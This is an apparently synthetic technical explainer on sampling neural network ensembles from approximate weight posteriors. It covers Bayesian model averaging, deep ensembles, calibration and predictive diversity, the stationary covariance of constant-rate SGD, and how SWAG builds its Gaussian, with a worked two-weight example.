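# Sampling Neural Network Ensembles from Approximate Weight Posteriors: SWAG and Stochastic Gradient MCMC

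## Distributions over network weights and the averaging of sampled models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, instead of one fixed value for each. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that fits the data. But a modern network has so many weights that a great many settings fit the data about equally well, and those settings can give different answers on inputs unlike the training examples. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of the possible settings, counting each in proportion to its plausibility given the data.

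Researchers cannot compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so they draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximate distribution. One method, stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), fits a Gaussian distribution to copies of the weights saved during training. A family of methods called stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) adds random noise to the training updates, so the weights keep moving among good settings instead of settling on one.

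### The posterior and the training loss

Write θ for all the weights of a network, collected in one long vector, and D for a training set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. A classifier turns each input into a list of probabilities, one per class. Bayes' rule for the weights is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the product of the probabilities that the network with weights θ gives to the correct labels of the training examples. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result so that it integrates to one gives the posterior p(θ | D). The rescaling constant p(D) is an integral over all possible weights, which is infeasible to compute for a large network.

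Samplers avoid p(D) by working with the potential energy, the negative log of likelihood times prior:

U(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ).

The posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)), so weights with lower energy are more probable. Since p(D) does not depend on θ, it drops out of the gradient of U, which is all that most samplers need.

The energy is also a familiar object under another name. As Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, point out, dividing U by n gives back the usual training loss with a regularizer. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance α² for every weight. Then −log p(θ) equals ‖θ‖²/(2α²) plus a constant, and

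U(θ)/n = (average cross-entropy on the training set) + ‖θ‖²/(2nα²) + constant.

The middle term is the penalty known as weight decay. If it is written as (λ/2)‖θ‖², then λ = 1/(nα²). For example, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a prior variance of 1/5 with 40,960 training images, which gives λ = 5/40,960, or about 0.00012, an ordinary value for an image classifier.

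The correspondence holds only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per training example, and the penalty enters through the loss. Batch normalization layers break the first condition because they rescale each example's activations using the other examples in the minibatch. Izmailov and colleagues therefore replaced them with filter response normalization, which normalizes each input separately. Some optimizers break the second condition by shrinking the weights directly in a separate step, and this shrinkage no longer matches the gradient of a Gaussian prior.

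### Averaging predictions

To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian approach averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This is the Bayesian prediction. Its Monte Carlo estimate replaces the integral with a mean over S sampled settings θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ˢ⁾:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θ⁽ˢ⁾).

The mean on the right is the model average, which is taken over predicted probabilities, not weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that does not work. Averaging probabilities can change the predicted class as well as lower the confidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, gives an example with three classes. One model predicts (0.51, 0.01, 0.48) and another predicts (0.01, 0.51, 0.48). The average is (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), so the third class has the highest probability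 although neither model ranked it first.

With S independent samples, the random error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across samples is at most 0.5, and averaging a hundred independent samples gives a standard error of at most 0.05. Successive samples from one run of a sampler are correlated, so they reduce the error less than the same number of independent samples would. Each sample also requires storage and a full pass through the network at prediction time. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, estimate that predictions from recent sampled networks can take up to a thousand times as much computation as predictions from a single network.

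The harder problem is sampling from the posterior. A natural shortcut is to approximate it with a Gaussian centred on a trained network, since Gaussians are easy to sample, but a Gaussian over d weights needs a covariance matrix with d(d+1)/2 distinct entries. A ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, has about 11.2 million weights in Sommer and Rügamer's comparison. Its covariance would have about 6.3 × 10¹³ distinct entries. At 4 bytes per number, these would take up roughly 250 terabytes, compared with 45 megabytes for the weights. Any Gaussian method at this scale must therefore discard most of the covariance, and SWAG is one way to choose what to keep. SG-MCMC doesn't require a covariance matrix over the weights, but its chains follow the posterior only approximately because they estimate gradients from small batches of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids that error by using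 the full dataset at every step, but Izmailov and colleagues note that it can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data to produce one sample.

### Single solutions and deep ensembles

Ordinary training with weight decay ends near a local minimum of U, which is a local maximum of the posterior density, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as crude Bayesian inference that approximates the whole posterior with a single point, the MAP solution. This does little harm if the posterior is narrow or if predictions hardly change across the region where it has mass. Neither condition is safe to assume for a network with far more weights than the data can determine.

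A point of high density is also not a typical sample. In a Gaussian over 11.2 million weights with standard deviation α in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every draw lies about 3,300α from it because there is far more volume at that distance. A region's contribution to the model average depends on its total probability, which is density times volume.

Each MAP solution lies in a basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, which many papers call a mode. Basins are less clearly separated than this term implies, since researchers have found curves of low loss that join separately trained solutions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that predictions vary little within a basin and a good deal between basins, so the first sample from a new basin improves the average more than another sample from a basin already sampled.

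A deep ensemble reaches several basins by training separate networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train the same architecture several times from different random starts, shuffle the data differently each time, and average the predicted probabilities. They use five networks by default, each trained on the full dataset. The older practice of giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes, top-1 error was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five.

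Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered them as an alternative to Bayesian methods, arguing that Bayesian averaging represents uncertainty about which single model is right, while an ensemble combines models into something more powerful than any of them. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members share one architecture and one training objective, so the ensemble, like the posterior, should collapse onto a single explanation as data accumulate. They regard it as a good approximation to the Bayesian prediction. Sommer and Rügamer hold that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. One reason for caution is that the ensemble gives each of its M networks a weight of 1/M, so a basin counts according to how often training lands in it, and the procedure does not tie that frequency to the basin's posterior probability.

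### Log loss and calibration error

Log loss is the negative log probability that a model gave to the correct answer, averaged over test examples, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.1 gives 2.303. Papers on Bayesian methods often report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as test log-likelihood or log predictive density, where higher is better. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster minimizes the expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. It therefore depends on both accuracy and calibration, and a lower log loss could come from an improvement in either or both.

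Calibration error measures only the second part. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the model assigns to the predicted class. It then averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, a bin of 100 predictions made with 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are correct, has a gap of 0.1.

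ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins, and it is easy to lower without improving the model in any other way. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, in which dividing the network's output scores by one constant chosen on validation data lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. This did not change the ranking of the classes, so the accuracy stayed the same. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a method has sampled weights well.

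### Predictive diversity

Predictive diversity measures how much the sampled models disagree, which neither score does. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The entropy of a list of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

This example compares two pairs of models on the same input. The models in one pair predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and those in the other both predict (0.5, 0.5). Entropies use natural logarithms and are in nats.

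| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of the members | Predictive diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693 | 0 |

The two averages are identical, and so are their log loss and calibration error, but the individual predictions differ. In the upper row, each model assigns a fairly high probability to one outcome, but the models favor different outcomes, which suggests that more training data could resolve the disagreement. In the lower row, every model assigns about equal probability to both outcomes.

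In information theory, this difference of entropies is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. Many researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it responds more to conflict among models than to ignorance. In a two-class problem, complete ignorance is usually represented by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for the first class, which gives a mutual information of 0.193 nats. If instead half the models are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues add that ensembles of five to ten networks are a coarse sample, likely to miss the less probable predictions altogether.

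More diversity does not always improve an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from the identity that an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a non-negative gap that grows as the members disagree. (This gap differs from the difference of entropies, though the two tend to rise and fall together. For the first pair in the table, the gap is 0.511.) In nearly 600 ensembles, they varied how strongly training pushed the members apart. This helped ensembles of small networks, but with large networks such as ResNet-18 it raised the members' own losses by more than it raised the gap, so the ensemble got worse. They attribute this to the many test inputs on which a large network is both confident and right, where disagreement can only make the predictions worse.

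### Good predictions and a good match to the posterior

Scores on held-out data measure how well a sampling method predicts, but not how well its samples represent the posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the difference in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, using a problem small enough for the exact posterior to be available. They generated 500 points from a curve, fitted a straight line, and ran SWAG with five learning rates between 0.001 and 10. The largest learning rate gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation to the posterior. The exact posterior put the slope between −1.96 and −1.79 with 95% probability, while the best-scoring SWAG fit put it between −4.46 and 0.74, so an analyst who chose that fit could not have concluded that the slope is negative.

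When a straight line is fitted to a curve, a distribution that is too wide can make up for the wrong model by covering more of the data. Even when the model is correctly specified, some approximations wider than the exact posterior beat it on test log-likelihood, as in a linear example with ten data points. Deshpande and colleagues explain that test log-likelihood estimates the distance between a method's predictions and the process that generated the data. This matches the distance to the exact Bayesian prediction only when that prediction is itself close to the truth.

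Testing how well samples match the posterior therefore requires a reference, such as a long HMC run. Comparing predictions is most informative, because many different weight vectors define the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but leaves every output the same. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the aim should be to compute the Bayesian prediction, and that a method may place its samples wherever they help do so, even if they are not faithful draws from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues question that aim, asking what is gained by approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

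## Why SGD at a constant learning rate scatters like a Gaussian

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a neural network's weights with a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. The gradient changes from batch to batch, so the weights keep moving even after training has reached a minimum of the loss. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training so that this movement dies out. If they hold it constant, the weights settle into a steady random scatter around the minimum.

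*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) derives the size and shape of this scatter and the conditions under which it matches the posterior. This analysis is the main theoretical motivation for SWAG, which takes its snapshots from an SGD run at a constant learning rate. It predicts the scatter accurately for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks violate several of its assumptions, most clearly in the flat directions of the loss, where the posterior is widest.

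### The stationary covariance

In the notation of Mandt and colleagues, N is the number of training examples, S is the number of examples in a minibatch and D is the number of weights. The loss is L(θ) = U(θ)/N, the potential energy per training example, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). Each update is

θ ← θ − ε ĝ(θ),

where ε is the learning rate and ĝ is the average gradient over the minibatch. On average ĝ equals the gradient over the full dataset, and the difference between the two is the gradient noise. If C is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, the noise has covariance C/S, because averaging S independent draws divides the variance by S.

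Four assumptions make the long-run behavior of this update solvable.

1. The noise is Gaussian. The central limit theorem makes this plausible, since the noise is a sum of many independent draws.
2. C is the same throughout the region in which the weights move. Mandt and colleagues also take it to have full rank, meaning that there is some noise in every direction.
3. The learning rate is small enough for a process in continuous time to stand in for the separate steps.
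4. Within the region the loss is a quadratic bowl, L(θ) = ½ θᵀAθ, with its minimum at θ = 0. The matrix A is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss. It is positive definite, so the loss curves upward in every direction.

Under these assumptions the weights follow an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a pull toward the center that grows in proportion to the distance:

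dθ = −εAθ dt + (ε/√S) B dW, with BBᵀ = C.

The first term moves the weights down the gradient, and dW is a small increment of Gaussian noise. After enough time the process reaches its stationary distribution, which is a Gaussian centered on the minimum. Further steps leave this distribution unchanged.

Its covariance Σ comes from a balance between the pull and the noise. One update multiplies the deviation from the minimum by (I − εA), where I is the identity matrix, and adds noise with covariance ε²C/S. After the update the covariance is therefore

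(I − εA) Σ (I − εA) + ε²C/S.

In the stationary distribution this equals Σ. Expanding the product and dividing by ε gives ΣA + AΣ − εAΣA = (ε/S)C. Because Σ is itself roughly proportional to ε, the term εAΣA is negligible at small learning rates, which leaves

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C.

Mandt and colleagues derive the same equation from the exact solution of the continuous process. The learning rate ε and batch size S enter only as the ratio ε/S. Raising this ratio widens the Gaussian by the same factor in every direction, as a higher temperature would. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, replaces ε/S with ε/(μS), where μ is one minus the momentum coefficient, so it changes the size of the scatter but not its shape.

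The balance uses only the covariance of the noise, so Σ does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the same kind of limit without assuming Gaussian noise, but claims a stationary covariance only for a linearized version of SGD, not for the nonlinear updates of a real model. The equation would not hold if the noise had infinite variance. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), studies of deep networks often find heavy-tailed gradient noise, and some researchers model it with infinite-variance distributions.

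### The learning rate that best matches the posterior

If the loss is quadratic, the posterior is also a Gaussian centered on the minimum, with covariance A⁻¹/N. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior. This is a measure of mismatch that equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Up to a constant it is

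½ [ N tr(AΣ) − log |Σ| ],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and |Σ| is the determinant. Taking the trace of the stationary equation gives tr(AΣ) = ε tr(C)/(2S). Since Σ scales with ε/S, log |Σ| equals D log(ε/S) plus a constant. The divergence becomes

½ [ (εN/2S) tr(C) − D log(ε/S) ] + constant.

The first term grows when the scatter is too wide and the second when it is too narrow. Setting the derivative with respect to ε/S to zero gives the matching learning rate:

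ε* = 2 (S/N) (D / tr C).

The Hessian no longer appears in the formula. To use the formula, we need only tr(C)/D, the average gradient variance per weight, which we can estimate during training by comparing the gradient of one example with the gradient of its minibatch.

For a model with one weight, where A = 2, C = 4, S = 100 and N = 50,000, the stationary equation reduces to 2AΣ = εC/S, so the SGD variance is εC/(2AS) = 0.01ε. The posterior variance is 1/(NA) = 10⁻⁵. The two variances are equal at a learning rate of 2 × (100/50,000) × (1/4) = 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, the SGD variance is 10⁻³, which is 100 times the posterior variance.

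That last figure relies on the continuous approximation. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the exact variance for discrete steps, which in this notation is ε(C/S)/(A(2 − εA)). At a rate of 0.001 the two formulas differ by 0.1%. At 0.1 the exact variance is 1.11 × 10⁻³, about 11% above the approximation. At a rate of 1 the steps overshoot so far that no stationary distribution exists.

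### Isotropic noise and noise that follows the curvature

A suitable learning rate always produces an exact match when there is only one weight, but with more weights a single rate can correct only the overall size of the scatter, not its shape, which depends on C.

If the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, then C = cI for some number c and the stationary equation gives Σ = (εc/2S) A⁻¹. This is proportional to the posterior covariance, so the matching rate gives the posterior exactly. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SWAG, illustrates this case with the function (x + y)² + 0.05(x − y)², which is 20 times more sharply curved along one diagonal than along the other. With isotropic noise, SGD spreads furthest along the shallow diagonal, as the posterior does.

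If C is proportional to A, with C = cA, the equation gives Σ = (εc/2S) I, so the scatter is the same in every direction whatever the shape of the posterior. The table adds a flat direction with A = 0.02 to the earlier example and uses the matching learning rate in each case. The proportional noise has C = 2A, which keeps C at 4 in the sharp direction.

| Direction | Posterior variance | SGD variance, C = 4 in both directions | SGD variance, C = 2A |
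|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, A = 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Flat, A = 0.02 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

When the gradient noise covariance is proportional to the curvature, SGD has the same variance in every direction, equal to what the posterior would have if every direction had the average curvature. This is twice the posterior variance in the sharp direction and about one-fiftieth of it in the flat one.

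Noise is proportional in this way, with C equal to A at the minimum, when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the data come from the model, and the dataset is large. So even in this best case for the statistical model, the scatter of SGD carries no information about the shape of the posterior.

Mandt and colleagues correct the shape by replacing the learning rate with a matrix H that rescales each update. They prove that H = (2S/N) C⁻¹ makes the stationary distribution equal to the posterior. They tested three versions of SGD on linear regression with data on wine quality and protein structure, and on logistic regression with data on skin color. The table gives the KL divergence from the posterior, where lower is better. The last row is SGLD, a sampler that adds extra noise to each update.

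| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, one rate per weight | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full matrix H | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The measured covariance of the SGD weights agreed closely with the stationary equation, so most of the mismatch in the top row comes from the shape of the noise rather than an error in the theory. The full matrix removes nearly all of this mismatch, but these models have about a dozen weights or fewer. For a ResNet-18, H would be as large as the full covariance matrix, whose size makes an exact Gaussian approximation impractical. Giving each weight its own rate is practical for a model of any size, but it helped little on two of the datasets and hurt on the third.

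### Single weight vectors and averages of them

A different covariance describes the average of many successive weight vectors from the same run. Mandt and colleagues find that the average of T of them has a covariance of approximately

(1/TS) A⁻¹ C A⁻¹.

Statisticians call this form a sandwich covariance because C sits between two copies of A⁻¹. The learning rate does not appear in it. A larger rate scatters the weights more widely but also makes successive positions less correlated, and these effects cancel in the average.

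If C = A, the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹/(TS). Averaging over one pass through the data, so that T = N/S, gives A⁻¹/N, which is the posterior covariance. Averaging therefore recovers the posterior's shape in exactly the case where the individual weight vectors don't have it. Each pass yields roughly one posterior sample, a rate that Mandt and colleagues argue no minibatch sampler can beat. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, individual weights have a variance of about 10⁻³, and averages over one pass have a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The variance of the averages is still twice the posterior variance because C is twice A.

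The approximation requires each average to cover enough steps for the weights to move freely along the flattest direction, and the learning rate to stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. Both conditions can hold only if the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is well below 2N/S. With N = 50,000 examples and batches of S = 100, that limit is 1,000, and the ratio in a network with nearly flat directions will be far higher.

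Maddox and colleagues cite the sandwich result when they relate SWAG to the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. The sandwich applies to averages, or to runs in which the learning rate decays. SWAG keeps individual snapshots from a run at a constant rate, so the stationary equation applies instead, and its Σ depends on the learning rate. Maddox and colleagues also tried estimators based on averages over blocks of steps, which converge to the sandwich, but saw no improvement in their networks.

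### Tests of the assumptions in deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the theory on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, trained on CIFAR-100. They estimated tr(C) during training and used it to compute the matching learning rate, which was about 4, compared with the 0.1 they would use in practice. After they allowed for momentum, the lowest computed rate was still between 1 and 3, while the usual rates are 0.1 or 0.01. Taken at face value, this means that SGD at a practical learning rate scatters much too little, the opposite of the one-weight example. But no one could train these networks at a rate of 4, so the formula doesn't give a usable learning rate.

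The low rank of the noise is part of the explanation. C is an average of N rank-one matrices, one for each training example, so its rank cannot exceed N. For a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images without random data augmentation, the noise acts in less than 0.5% of the directions, but the matching formula sets D to the full 11.2 million weights. Maddox and colleagues did not measure the rank, but they cite earlier evidence that it is low and suggest replacing D with the rank or an effective number of parameters. This would lower the computed learning rate but would not restore the match, because the noise produces no scatter in the remaining directions, while the posterior has some width in every direction.

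The evidence on whether C stays constant is mixed. In networks trained from scratch, tr(C) changed during training but was nearly constant in the final phase, when the learning rate was constant. Maddox and colleagues point out that a constant trace does not prove that the individual entries of C are constant.

The assumption that the loss is a quadratic bowl fails more plainly. At the end of training, the eigenvalues of the PreResNet-164's Hessian, which measure the loss's curvature along its principal directions, ranged from −272 to 3580. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in that direction, so training had not stopped at a minimum and no Gaussian posterior exists there. Other work has found paths along which the loss is completely flat, where the Hessian A has an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no inverse.

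### How closely the noise follows the curvature

The shape of the scatter depends on how C relates to A, and many later papers assume that the two are proportional. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) shows why this cannot be exact in a trained classifier. The standard argument for proportionality requires the network's probabilities to equal the true frequencies of the labels. Each training image has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which takes infinitely large weights.

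They measured both matrices within single layers of small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The two had nearly the same principal directions, and the noise variance along them grew as a power of the curvature. With a squared-error loss the exponent was close to 1, as the proportional case requires. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it ranged from 1.08 to 1.51. Their explanation is that A averages the Hessians of the individual examples, while C depends on the average of their squares, which gives extra weight to examples with high curvature.

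In the stationary equation, the SGD variance in each direction is proportional to C divided by A. If C grows as A to the power 1.5, the variance grows as the square root of the curvature. A direction 100 times sharper than another would then have 10 times the SGD variance but a hundredth of the posterior variance. The exponents describe single layers of about 2,500 weights, though, and Zhang and colleagues find that a single power law need not hold across layers.

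Noise and curvature are also positively related in models well beyond these small classifiers. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives this relation for diffusion models of any architecture. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in the setting it analyzes, the noise variance in a direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, up to constants. This work offers little support for isotropic noise, the case in which one learning rate recovers the posterior.

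### Flat directions

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, trained a small language model with 6.6 million weights, launched 50 independent SGD runs from the same point, and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 sharpest directions. The variance leveled off at about the same value in all 20 directions, and that value grew in proportion to the learning rate, as the stationary equation predicts for noise proportional to curvature. At higher learning rates the continuous approximation increasingly underestimated the variance, partly because it leaves out terms that matter when steps are large.

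In nearly flat directions, by contrast, the variance kept growing throughout the run in a smaller model whose whole Hessian could be computed. The theory predicts growth in proportion to the number of steps, so in these directions the run has no stationary distribution, and the width of the scatter depends on when training stops.

These experiments drew every minibatch independently from the full dataset. Ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch (one pass through the data), and *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that this changes the result. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the noise over the epoch must add up to zero, because the minibatches together make up the full dataset. Each noise term is therefore slightly negatively correlated with the others in its epoch. With 500 minibatches per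 epoch, the correlation between neighboring steps is only −0.002, but together these small correlations cancel the random walk.

In sharp directions, the pull toward the minimum erases each disturbance long before the epoch ends, so the cancellation has little effect and the variance is the same in every direction. Below a certain curvature, the cancellation dominates and the variance shrinks in proportion to the curvature, whereas the posterior variance grows as the curvature falls. If one flat direction has a tenth of the curvature of another, the posterior variance along it is 10 times larger and the SGD variance is 10 times smaller. Kühn and Rosenow confirmed the SGD pattern along the 5,000 sharpest directions of LeNet, a small image classifier. Their result is more relevant to SWAG, which takes its snapshots from ordinary epoch-based training.

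The scatter can also vanish. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks without nonlinear units and finds that the stationary distribution collapses to a single point when the labels contain no noise. A network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on each one, so the gradient noise covariance C is zero at the solution, but the posterior for a finite dataset still has width there.

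*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion without assuming a quadratic bowl. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach, and derives a local steady state that resembles the posterior at a changed temperature, with too much probability in the accessible regions. The derivation replaces the direction-dependent noise with a single number for each region, ignoring the relation between noise and curvature that the other studies measured, so it is weak evidence that the scatter has the right shape.

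Because there is no usable formula for the learning rate, Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing the one that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. This selects for good predictions, which don't require an accurate approximation of the posterior, as Deshpande and colleagues showed with a regression.

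## How SWAG builds and samples its Gaussian

SWAG extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which keeps only the mean of the weights that one SGD run passes through.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, started from a network that had completed about 75% of its ordinary training and continued with SGD at a constant, fairly high learning rate. At the end of each epoch they saved a snapshot θ and updated a running mean,

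θ̄ ← (n θ̄ + θ) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of snapshots already in the mean. They also tried a cyclical learning rate, which falls gradually and then jumps back up, and saved a snapshot at each low point.

At a constant learning rate, SGD moves around the edge of a low-loss region without reaching the middle, much as draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never land near its center. The mean of SGD's weight snapshots lies in the middle of the region. In one experiment, a Wide ResNet-28-10 image classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 from a random start with the learning rate fixed at 0.05. Individual snapshots classified about 65% of the test images correctly, but the mean of the snapshots from epoch 140 to epoch 300 reached 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training with a falling learning rate. The usual recipe, which starts from a partly trained network, raised the accuracy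 of a PreResNet-164 on the same data from 78.5% to 79.8% without extra epochs.

Averaging weights works here because the snapshots come from one run and lie close together. Let f(θ) be the predicted probability of some class, and write each snapshot as θ̄ + Δᵢ. For small deviations,

f(θ̄ + Δᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · Δᵢ.

The deviations sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel when we average the snapshots' predictions. The prediction at the mean weights therefore differs from the averaged prediction only by terms of order Δ², while two snapshots differ from each other by terms of order Δ. With a PreResNet-164, consecutive snapshots chose the same label for at most 87.3% of the images. The network with averaged weights chose the same label as the averaged predictions for 95.3%.

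The averaged network also had a slightly higher training loss, including weight decay, than the ordinary SGD solution, although its test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower. The center of the SWAG Gaussian is therefore not a MAP solution.

A single averaged network has no predictive diversity. Snapshot ensembles, which *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) contrasts with SWA, preserve this diversity by storing the individual networks and averaging their predictions. SWAG instead measures how widely the snapshots spread and samples new networks with a similar spread.

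### The moments and the deviation matrix

Let d be the number of weights, T the number of snapshots and K the number of recent deviations to keep. During the constant-rate run, the algorithm of Maddox and colleagues maintains three records:

1. The running mean θ̄ of the snapshots.
2. The running mean of their squares, avg(θ²), with each weight squared separately.
3. The deviation matrix D̂. After each snapshot θᵢ, the algorithm updates the mean to θ̄ᵢ and adds the column θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ. Once D̂ has K columns, each new column replaces the oldest.

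At the end of the run, the final mean becomes θ_SWA, the center of the Gaussian. Two matrices describe the spread:

Σ_diag = diag( avg(θ²) − θ_SWA² )

Σ_low-rank = D̂D̂ᵀ / (K − 1)

The SWAG distribution is a Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank).

The diagonal matrix gives each weight its own variance but no correlation with any other weight. The low-rank matrix includes correlations, but its K columns span at most K directions, so samples drawn from it alone would not vary in any other direction. Both matrices contain the variance of every weight, so SWAG multiplies their sum by one half to avoid counting it twice. This also halves every covariance, since Σ_diag contributes none. Two weights with a correlation of 0.8 across the snapshots therefore have a correlation of about 0.4 in the SWAG Gaussian.

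Maddox and colleagues measure deviations from the running mean because the final mean is unknown until the run ends. Storing the last K snapshots and subtracting the final mean afterwards would take the same memory.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with two weights, K = 3, and three snapshots, (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1). The published algorithm also includes the starting weights in the mean, but the example omits them.

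| Snapshot | Running mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The three snapshots have mean θ_SWA = (2, 1). Their mean squares are 20/3 and 5/3, so Σ_diag has variances 20/3 − 4 = 2.67 and 5/3 − 1 = 0.67. The deviations give Σ_low-rank variances of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and 1/2 = 0.5, with a covariance of 1/2 = 0.5. SWAG averages the two matrices, which gives variances of 2.58 and 0.58 and a covariance of 0.25. The ordinary sample covariance matrix of the snapshots has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.

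The gap has two causes. First, SWAG measures each snapshot's deviation from a running mean that already includes that snapshot. Early in the run the mean includes little else, so the deviations are too small, and the first is always zero. This lowers the covariance from 1 to 0.5. Second, the factor of one half lowers it again to 0.25. The variances shrink less because they also include Σ_diag, which uses the final mean, although it divides by 3 where the sample covariance divides by 2.

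In a long, steady run, the running mean hardly matters. If the snapshots were independent draws, the deviation of snapshot i would have 1 − 1/i of the true covariance, a shortfall of less than 1% for the last 20 of 140 snapshots. The correlations stay halved however long the run is.

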